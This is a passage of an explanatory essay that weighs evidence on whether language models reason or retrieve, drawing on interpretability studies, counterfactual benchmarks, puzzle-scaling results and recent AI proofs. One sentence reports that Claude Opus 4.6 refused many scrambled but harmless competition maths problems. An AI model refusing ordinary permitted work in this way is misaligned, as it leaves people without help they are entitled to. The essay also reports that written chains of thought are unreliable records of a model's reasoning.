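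This held for models with at least 2 billion parameters. Results for smaller models were mixed, and sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events. The threshold rests on only eleven models, and four of the six below it were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, so age and training data may explain part of the difference. The distinctions appeared in a more regular order. As model size, training and layer depth increased, models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

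The directions also reflected how much people disagree. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicts people's answers from a sentence's position along three of the directions, and tested it on each sentence after fitting it to all the other sentences. The table shows some results for Gemma-2-9B, where people were asked whether an event was possible.

| Event | People who called it possible | Share predicted from the directions | Share predicted from sentence probability |
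|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Going without sleep for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Going without sleep for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Going without sleep for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Michael Lepori told Brown University that the models seem to have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The directions pass the tests of breadth and selectivity fairly well. But a direction can separate ice from fire as ways to cool a drink without encoding why fire doesn't work, and the experiment didn't test whether a model could work out what would follow if fire did cool things.

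The evidence that models use the directions is preliminary. When Lepori and colleagues pushed Gemma-2-2B towards "impossible", the model completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "new song" and "video game" instead of "spoon". But another continuation described measuring furniture with a laser, which is possible. The continuations became more surprising as the push went from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, as the account predicts. However, the researchers compared these pushes with no push, not with random ones, which might also have produced strange sentences.

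### From Dallas to Austin

A model could have concepts and still answer questions by recalling whole sentences. Anthropic's 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also produced the trace of 36 + 59, examined the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which seems to need two steps. A model that works out the answer should get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. But "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" must appear together in plenty of training text, so the model could also have learned to output "Austin" without identifying Texas first.

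The researchers' map of active features contained both routes to "Austin", one through Texas and a weaker one directly from Dallas. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, taken from a prompt about a Californian city, Claude answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople".

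No stored sentence links Dallas to Constantinople, so the second step must have found the capital of whatever place the edit supplied, as a general procedure would. This is much closer to the currency test than amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge was. However, it was only one carefully studied prompt, and Anthropic reported that its maps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

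### A pattern with interchangeable words

Some inferences depend only on form, unlike finding a capital, which relies on knowledge of particular places. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants syllables in patterns such as ABA and argued that the infants had learned a rule about variables. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a similar task to Llama3-70B. A prompt might contain "lamp river lamp", then "coin tiger coin", then "cloud fork", and the model has to continue with "cloud". The words came at random from the model's vocabulary, so the combinations were almost certainly new and associations between particular words were no help. The model got 95% right.

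Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three groups of attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each fetch information from earlier positions:

1. In early layers, heads at the third word of each example find the earlier word that matches it. They pass on that word's position in the example and largely drop its identity. "Lamp" and "coin" both become something like "A".
2. In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt look back at these results and predict that the next item will be an A again.
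3. In late layers, heads look up which word is the A of the unfinished example and bring back "cloud".

Researchers tested this account with pairs of prompts that have the same answer. One prompt has "lamp river lamp" as an example and ends in "cloud fork", so the ABA rule gives "cloud". The other has "river lamp lamp" and ends in "fork cloud", so the ABB rule also gives "cloud". If the early and middle heads carry a variable rather than a word, copying their output from the second prompt into the first should make the model apply ABB to "cloud fork" and favour "fork", which is wrong for both prompts. The scores did shift towards "fork". When the researchers disabled the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to disable nearly all the other heads to get the same result.

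Yang and colleagues see their findings as strikingly at odds with the view that language models are approximate retrieval engines. That seems right for this task, because the model retrieves only from the prompt. But copying one of two words is a very short inference, and Kambhampati's doubts are mostly about long ones. The variables also weren't perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs kept some trace of the particular words. This might help explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

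The mechanism seems to depend on the network's training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on the same kind of pattern. They found heads like those of the first stage, but the networks applied the rule differently, by rotating their activations so that either A or B ended up where the output layer reads it. To measure how far a network relied on variables, they changed "A" to "B" at one position in the activations and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer.

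With a vocabulary of 50 words the answer never switched, with 100 it switched 5% of the time, and with 500 or more it nearly always switched. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the switch rate for 100 words to 95%. In another version, each word appeared in training only as an A or only as a B. The networks still did almost perfectly on new sequences of the same kind, but the answer almost never switched. They had learned which words go in which role, and with a small vocabulary they failed when the roles were reversed.

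Networks with small vocabularies developed the variables if training continued long after they had mastered the task, as in grokking. The transformer design wasn't essential either, since plain multi-layer perceptrons showed the same signs. As with the Manhattan routes, varied data made the more general solution more likely, presumably because no shortcut worked for all of it.

### Unspoken words as a workspace

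The Dallas trace needed a separate map for every prompt. In July 2026 Anthropic published a more general method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The method looks for internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. The paper borrows the idea of a workspace from a neuroscience theory that the brain shares a small selection of its information among many specialised processes, and that people can report this selection and reason with it.

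The Jacobian lens measures how a tiny change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, and averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying an activation vector h by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. In any single text, an activation may promote a word for reasons specific to that text. Averaging filters out these effects, so the score reflects the activation's general tendency to make the model say the word sooner or later.

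Each word has a direction at each layer. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

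They repeated this with 50 two-step questions and randomly chosen replacements. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers did. This suggests that the model represents the animal before the number of legs, and that the exchange did not alter the answer directly through a trace of "8" in the direction for "spider".

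A concept should also serve more than one purpose. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in different prompts, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly active, so the model may have stored the concept in a form the lens doesn't capture.

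The same information can guide a model without passing through these directions. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

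Removing the ten most active directions at each position had similarly uneven effects. The strongest version reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. Accuracy barely fell on multiple-choice factual questions and sentiment judgements, and the effect on predictions of ordinary text was also much smaller. Most next-token prediction therefore doesn't seem to need this form of inference. But the base model already had the workspace after pretraining alone, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it.

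### Objections to the workspace account

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop workspace theory, welcomed the parallels but pointed out that a transformer has almost nothing like the feedback loops that sustain a thought in the brain. For this section, whether the model reasons through these states matters more than whether the comparison with the brain holds.

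Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the modular addition and Othello networks, was convinced that models store intermediate results in some such space. His team reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He also proposed a rival explanation for some of the two-step results. The direction for "Paris" may be roughly the sum of a direction for Frenchness and one for capital cities. A question about the capital of the country that makes champagne could then activate both directions at once, and their sum would be "Paris" without the model first working out the country.

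If so, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the country at the same layers. In Anthropic's experiments, swapping the country worked better in the middle layers, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely in general. But on some of the prompts he examined in Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well. He found other cases harder to explain away. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top lens results were 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, matching the order of the calculation.

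Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and that some of its readings make no sense. They also note that it produces an unstructured list, which may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating that the eight legs belong to the spider. Models must handle such relations somehow, since Llama could keep Bob's drink apart from Carla's, but the lens doesn't show how. Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts, but also many more unimportant ones and more noise.

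### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models often can't recall a fact in the reverse of the direction they learned it, and called this the reversal curse. A model that has concepts of both Tom Cruise and his mother ought to be able to identify either person from the other. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When they then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the right name was no more probable than a random one. With real facts, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time.

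The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the problem lay in what training had stored. Nanda's description of factual recall suggests why. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", its early layers identify the name, and multi-layer perceptrons use it much like a database key to retrieve stored facts about him, including basketball and Chicago. This happens before the text shows which fact is needed. Attention later selects the relevant one.

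A network trained to predict the next token stores facts like a printed phone book, which makes it easy to find a number from a name but not a name from a number. To predict *Abyssal Melodies* after "Uriah Hawthorne composed", the network has to retrieve the title from the composer's name. Training on that sentence does not reward it for learning to retrieve the composer from the title. The asymmetry comes from the training objective, which is to predict each token from the earlier ones.

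Common facts appear in both orders in a large body of text, which hides the problem in everyday use. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text, and the models did much better on reversed questions. In 2025 Boshi Wang and Huan Sun traced the failure to transformers representing the same thing differently as a subject and as an object, and overcame it on artificial data with a different model design and training objective. Neither result shows that ordinary next-token training on a fact in one order teaches a model the other order.

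### Two steps without writing them down

Storage of this kind also makes it harder to combine facts. To get from Dallas to Austin in one pass, a model has to retrieve Texas and then use it as the key to retrieve Austin. But each token goes through the layers only once. If the model retrieves Texas after the layers that hold facts about states, it can no longer use those layers to look up the capital.

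In 2024 Eden Biran and colleagues found evidence of such delays. When a model answered a two-step question wrongly, they copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the intermediate result could pass through the layers in between again. In up to about two thirds of these cases, some version of this procedure produced the right answer.

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught models pairs of invented facts, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models learned both facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to give the birthplace straight away, they did no better than chance if the two facts had come from separate documents. They succeeded if both facts had appeared in the same document, or if one was a real fact from pretraining. The models can therefore take two steps without writing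 them out in some cases, but good scores on familiar facts may not carry over to newly learned ones.

Newer models do better on real facts. Nanda says the leading ones can take two or three steps in a single pass, and Sonnet 4.5's results on the spider question and similar ones suggest the same. But these questions are about well-known animals and countries, so they aren't a repeat of the test with invented facts learned separately.

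Models may look facts up by key but be able to use what they retrieve as an abstraction, which would explain both the successes and the failures. Once a model has "Texas", it can use it in many later steps, wherever it came from. But whether the model retrieves "Texas" depends on the order in which the training text stated the fact, and it can do a second lookup only if the next fact is available in a later layer. A model might therefore need to store the same fact at more than one depth. Writing "Texas" down avoids this, because the word then re-enters at the first layer as an ordinary token. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues removed the workspace directions from Sonnet 4.5, its results on school mathematics problems held up much better if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer at once.

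## Tests that change the surface and keep the rule

Most of the experiments so far needed access to a network's activations, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. But anyone who can send a model questions can change a problem in ways that shouldn't matter and see whether its answers get worse.

### What should stay the same

A model that applies a rule should do equally well with new names, numbers or conventions, while one that retrieves similar cases should do worse as problems become less familiar.

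*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) gives a way to measure how much a model's next-token probabilities move when a prompt changes but its logic stays the same, in which case they should hardly move. Suppose a model completes "47 + 38 =" with 85 with probability 0.95 and with 75 with probability 0.05, but these probabilities become 0.80 and 0.20 when the same sum is about apples. The total variation distance between the two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. It would be 0 if adding the apples left the probabilities unchanged.

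A model can learn to apply one rule consistently even when its training doesn't enforce this. Small networks trained to add modulo 113 learned a single procedure for every pair of numbers, though nothing in the loss required them to. Højer is right that the training of language models never enforces this kind of consistency and at most reproduces regularities in the data, but is wrong to conclude from this that they don't reason. We have to test a model to find out whether it is consistent.

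Changing a convention is a harder test than changing a name, because the right answer changes too. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column is worth nine times the one to its right, instead of ten times. To add 47 and 38, we first add 7 and 8 to get fifteen, which is one nine and six units, so we write 6 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 86. The method is the same as in base 10, except that we carry at nine instead of ten. A model that retrieves the familiar sum will answer 85. The test has to leave out sums such as 42 + 36, because the answer is 78 in both bases.

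A model that gives a wrong answer in base 9 may still have the rule. It might have misread the instruction or made an error while carrying out the right procedure. Most people who can add would probably also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10. Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *What is AI reasoning?*, define reasoning as exact rule application and stress that it is a process, so right answers alone don't establish it. By the same logic, a wrong answer doesn't show which step went wrong.

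It isn't clear that the output of a base model, which has only been through pretraining, is an attempt at a correct answer. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) points out that good textbooks contain wrong answers followed by explanations of the mistake. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be predicting such a passage. The paper therefore warns against drawing conclusions about chatbots from the errors of base models.

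### Base 9, altered chess and a fictional Python

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven tasks, each in its usual form and with a changed convention. They also asked an easier question to check that a model had understood the change. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, since 48 is followed by 50 in base 9 and by 49 in base 10. The table shows how often GPT-4 got two-digit sums and this check right.

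| Base | Answering at once | Working step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | Next-number check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 mostly got the concept of base 9 right but often failed to add correctly in it. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This is consistent with its answers depending on how familiar a base is as well as on the rule for addition.

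The column with worked examples supports the other side. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so sixteen examples can't have supplied the answers. The examples must have helped GPT-4 apply a procedure that it had applied badly or not at all without them. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the gap narrowed but didn't close.

They also tested GPT-4 on longer numbers. If it made errors independently and at the same rate in every column, its accuracy on four-digit sums should be the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums. This predicts 14.9% in base 9, where GPT-4 scored 14.6%, and 54.8% in base 16, where it scored 9.1%. Occasional errors in applying the rule could explain the base 9 score but could hardly explain the base 16 score.

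Most of the other tasks showed a similar drop. When a fictional version of Python counted list positions from 1 instead of 0, GPT-4's accuracy at predicting what programs would output fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. When knights and bishops swapped their starting squares, its accuracy at judging whether four-move chess openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would get 50%. Its accuracy on a logic task fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises were rewritten to contradict common sense.

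Some of these changes also make a task harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone asked for a note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, partly because models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the changed version too.

### School problems with new numbers

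GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that developers have long used to compare models. Because it is public, a model may have seen the answers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored noticeably higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, though, the drop was negligible.

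The researchers also added clauses to the problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. In a longer version, the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so an hour costs $24. The longest version adds a 25% discount, which lowers the total to $18. Every model did worse on longer problems. But the extra clauses change what has to be calculated, so these results are weak evidence about whether surface changes matter.

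The best-known test adds an irrelevant clause to an arithmetic word problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185. Adding such clauses reduced accuracy by as much as 65%.

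Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models match a problem to similar ones from training, where a number mentioned in this way usually had to be subtracted. One of their own results fits this explanation poorly. They put eight worked solutions of the same problem into the prompt, with different numbers and without the extra clause. A system that copied the steps of the nearest example would have got the answer right, but the strongest models they compared hardly improved. The models may instead have learned, as many schoolchildren do, that school problems rarely contain a number one doesn't need.

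Two years later, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the openly available models. With only 100 original problems, one extra mistake lowers a model's score by a point, so a drop of a few points may be due to chance. Their analysis allowed for some templates being harder than others, and they found a significant change in only 8 of the 20 models. For five of these eight, the effect disappeared under all four other prompt formats they tried, including one that asked for a short program instead of a worked answer.

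The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so that 44 and 58 count for 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.40. When they controlled for this total, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. But larger numbers are rarer in training text as well as harder to calculate with, so part of what this correction removes could be the effect that the retrieval view predicts.

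The results from Długosz and colleagues rule out the claim that every model depends on having seen the exact problem. They don't bear on the kiwi problem, because the study left out both OpenAI's models and problems with irrelevant clauses. The warning about textbooks also applies to some of the eight affected models, such as Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, because they are base models.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the same 100 problems and included tests with distracting information. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed on those tests. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format. Some of this progress may come from familiarity, because the kiwi problem and its templates have been public since 2024.

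### Scrambled competition problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made much stranger changes to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They wrote the text backwards, laid it out along a winding path through a grid, interleaved it with a second problem or declared that "most" now meant "least". They explained each change in the prompt, so anyone could undo it with pen and paper, and the mathematics stayed the same.

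The changes did little to reduce the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered problems, and these refusals don't show whether it could solve them. Among openly available models, accuracy fell by up to 54% on average.

The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini show that a model can get past a very unfamiliar surface, but not how it then solves the problem. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, whose solutions are public, so a model that unscrambled the text could in principle recall the answer. A better test would scramble unpublished problems.

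A further experiment by Golikov and colleagues more clearly separates knowing a method from carrying it out. They gave models several unrelated, unscrambled problems in a row and scored only the last. Openly available models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters did worse on that problem than when they received it alone. A model that can solve a problem alone but not after three others still has the method. Golikov and colleagues found that its attention had drifted to its own earlier working.

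Ordinary typing errors still lower accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapped letters lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 97% to 82%, and errors from hitting neighbouring keys lowered it to 93%. Across several tasks, neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy more when it reasoned at length before answering. A misspelt word breaks into different tokens, so the errors probably first affect how the model reads the problem. Oddly, though, the model coped with thoroughly scrambled text when told how to undo it.

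The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes olympiad-style problems where renaming variables, adding irrelevant details or moving the same mathematics to another subject made leading models fail. Because these examples were selected, they show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

### Unfamiliar chess positions

The results for chess are much worse. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) asked leading models for moves in positions ranging from familiar to very unlike anything in recorded games. It scored each move by how much worse it was than the best move, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A loss of 900 centipawns is roughly equal to giving away a queen.

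| Positions | Gemini: average loss | Gemini: illegal moves | Claude Opus: average loss | Claude Opus: illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.0 | 0.2% | 34.8 | 2.2% |
| Less familiar | 207.2 | 8.2% | 434.1 | 17.0% |
| Unfamiliar | 728.6 | 51.6% | 829.7 | 72.0% |

Marcus's individual games couldn't provide figures like these. The rules for moving pieces are the same in every row, so a model that reliably applied them shouldn't go from one illegal move in 500 to one in two. Unfamiliar positions may leave fewer legal moves, for instance when a king is in check, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The retrieval view predicts the results well in this domain. Another possible explanation is that the models have learned the rules but lose track of the pieces, as the Manhattan network lost track of the taxi.

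The study found the same decline in GPT-5. With minimal reasoning, its average loss was about 16 times as high in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones, and with more reasoning the ratio was even higher. The study infers that reasoning mostly amplifies memorisation. But the ratio can rise even if the model improves in both kinds of position. If the average loss fell from 20 to 5 centipawns in familiar positions and from 320 to 200 in unfamiliar ones, the ratio would rise from 16 to 40, although the loss had fallen by more centipawns in the unfamiliar positions.

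Reinforcement learning may explain why a model would cope with a scrambled competition problem but not with a strange chess position. Developers use a great many mathematical problems with checkable answers for this training, and probably far fewer chess positions. Even if so, such training doesn't solve the problem in general. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models that had been trained with reinforcement learning. On problems whose premises contradict known facts, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0%. The study reports that the models recited what they knew instead of using the premise.

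### Larger puzzles and the Apple study

Researchers can also make a problem bigger without changing its rule. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" as problems became more complex. According to Quanta Magazine, surprisingly simple conditions caused the collapse, and other research has found that reasoning models can fail even when they have the necessary algorithm and enough computing power to run it. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published similar results, wants a system that can "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

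A collapse looks like strong evidence against a rule, because a system that applies one should get gradually worse as problems get longer. But some puzzles get longer very quickly. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose a model knows the method and makes a mistake once in every 1,000 moves:

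| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

If a model makes a mistake about once every 1,000 moves, its accuracy on whole puzzles would collapse as discs are added, even though its error rate per move stays the same. The position of the first mistake would be more informative. If the model is applying a rule with occasional slips, the first mistake should come after about 1,000 moves on average, in any puzzle long enough. If it is retrieving a memorized solution, it may go wrong near the start of a puzzle of unfamiliar size, even though it can make far more moves without a mistake in a familiar one.

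Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames the collapse on a quirk in how developers trained the older models. He told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue", but the article includes no figures or independent tests of this claim. Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Apple didn't make its researchers available for interviews.

Success on the original puzzles wouldn't show which of the two explanations is right, because Kambhampati also expects newer models, which are trained on more examples, to get further before they fail. A rerun would have to use puzzles well beyond the sizes a model is likely to have been trained on, and avoid puzzles that have been in the news since 2025.

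### Right answers from the wrong rule

A high score on unfamiliar problems can also be misleading. Quanta Magazine describes a study by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did very well on a carefully designed set of analogy-like visual puzzles, but often by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

In puzzles of this kind, a few pairs of pictures show a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new picture. Suppose that every example keeps the largest shape and removes the others, and that the largest shape is always blue. The rules "keep the largest shape" and "keep the blue shape" then both fit every example. If the largest shape in the new picture is also blue, both rules give the right answer.

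To check which rule a solver used, a tester can either ask it to state the rule or show it a new picture where the largest shape is red. The new picture is safer with a language model, because the rule the model writes down may not be the one that produced its answer.

### How much the written steps do

Several experiments suggest that a model's chain of thought is not a reliable place to look for the rule. Besides the Arizona State experiment with incorrect steps, the same laboratory trained a model only on correct chains and found that it still sometimes wrote an invalid chain before a correct solution, according to Quanta Magazine. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that rows of dots could work in place of a readable chain. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal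 effect on their answers to math questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered the models' scores.

The dots are the clearest case because they contain no information about the problem, so any reasoning has to happen in the activations. Each dot gives the network another position to compute at, and later positions can use the results through attention. But every dot enters the first layer as the same token, so it can't carry an intermediate result back to the early layers as a written word can. Extra dots should therefore help more with work the network can do in parallel than with long sequences in which each step needs the result of the last. That may be why models could combine newly learned facts from separate documents only when they wrote out their reasoning.

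A chain of reasoning can matter to the answer even if many of its steps have little effect individually. If up to 60% of the steps do almost nothing, at least 40% still have some effect, and some of the others may only be redundant. When a chain gives the same intermediate result twice, removing either mention changes nothing, but removing both might ruin the answer. Models often repeat and recheck their work, so many steps could be dispensable for this reason.

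Like the Arizona State experiment, these results show that a chain of thought is an unreliable record of how a model got its answer, but they don't show that the model retrieved the answer. Kambhampati thinks it did, because given how developers train these models, describing each step before giving the solution would be much harder than guessing the solution. That is plausible for familiar problems, where a guess has a good chance of being right, but less plausible for a problem that nobody has solved.

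### The new proofs

OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem in May 2026 seems to be strong evidence against the retrieval view, since there was no solution to look up. Some other recent successes are weaker evidence. For example, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI on 67 problems, but Quanta Magazine says that the AI "rediscover[ed] or improve[d]" solutions, and the rediscovered ones may have been in the training data.

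Kambhampati calls these "wondrous times" and doesn't think the proofs refute him. He argues that in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, developers can train a model on ever more examples of successful steps. The model can then combine these steps, and a check will show whether the result works. In many systems, ordinary software also guides the model and tests its output. AlphaProof Nexus from Google DeepMind, for instance, relies on Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

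Bubeck says that the model that produced the unit distance proof reasoned as a human would, in its chain of thought alone, and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". If he is right, no outside program discarded the model's bad attempts while it was working.

This matters because stitching steps together isn't enough to find a long proof. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model has ten plausible candidates for each. That makes 10²⁰ possible sequences, very few of which prove anything. Without an outside checker, the model itself must be good at choosing the next step, in a combination it has never encountered. Kambhampati can still call this approximate retrieval, but the term then covers most of what mathematicians do when they apply known techniques to a new problem. The proof rules out the retrieval of whole solutions and makes it unlikely that the model merely copies the nearest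 one.

It doesn't follow that the model reasons as people do. Mitchell and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, both reminded Quanta Magazine that in the 1990s it was hard to imagine brute-force search beating Garry Kasparov at chess, which it then did. A correct proof also doesn't show the failed attempts that came before it. A model that finds one proof in a thousand attempts may be extremely useful to mathematicians, but it applies its methods much less reliably than one that succeeds half the time. To tell which kind of model this is, outsiders would need the number of attempts and the raw chains of thought, which OpenAI keeps private.
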